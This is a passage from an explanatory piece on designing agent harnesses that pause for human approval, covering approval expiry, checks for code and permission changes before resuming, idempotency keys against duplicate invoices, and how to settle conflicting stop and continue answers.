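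The developer should set **an expiry date** for each question, even though waiting indefinitely is convenient for a framework because its designers can't know how long an answer will stay valid. The question about the migration might expire at the end of the week. After that, clicking "continue" in the old message should produce a new question with current figures instead of restarting the work.

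**The harness should check for changes before the agent resumes.** Suppose that at six in the morning a colleague changes the code that calculates sales tax. The agent's saved copy is now out of date, and resuming could overwrite the colleague's work. The harness should compare the current code with the saved version, and check that the project is still active and that the agent still has permission to work on it. A small change may only require the agent to update its copy. If the change affects what the owner approved, the harness should ask for approval again. It should repeat the check just before the agent alters the invoices table, because more can change while the agent works.

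Durable execution skips only the steps it has recorded, so the agent needs separate protection against doing the same thing twice. Suppose the agent asks the billing system to issue a corrected invoice, and the connection fails before the reply arrives. The harness has no record of success, so after the restart it sends the request again, and the customer gets two invoices.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the harness attaches to a request and reuses if it resends the request. When the billing system receives a key it has already processed, it returns the first result instead of issuing another invoice. If the billing system doesn't support these keys, the agent should check whether the invoice exists before trying again.

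Pausing can cause duplicate actions even when nothing fails. When a LangGraph run resumes, the framework restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, so an action placed before the question in that step happens twice. Developers can avoid this by putting the action after the question or in a separate step.

Answers need the same protection. If the owner clicks "stop" and the engineer on duty clicks "continue", the harness should accept one answer, close the question and show both people what happened. If the two answers arrive almost together, "stop" should win, because restarting a saved run is easier than recalling an invoice that the agent has already sent.
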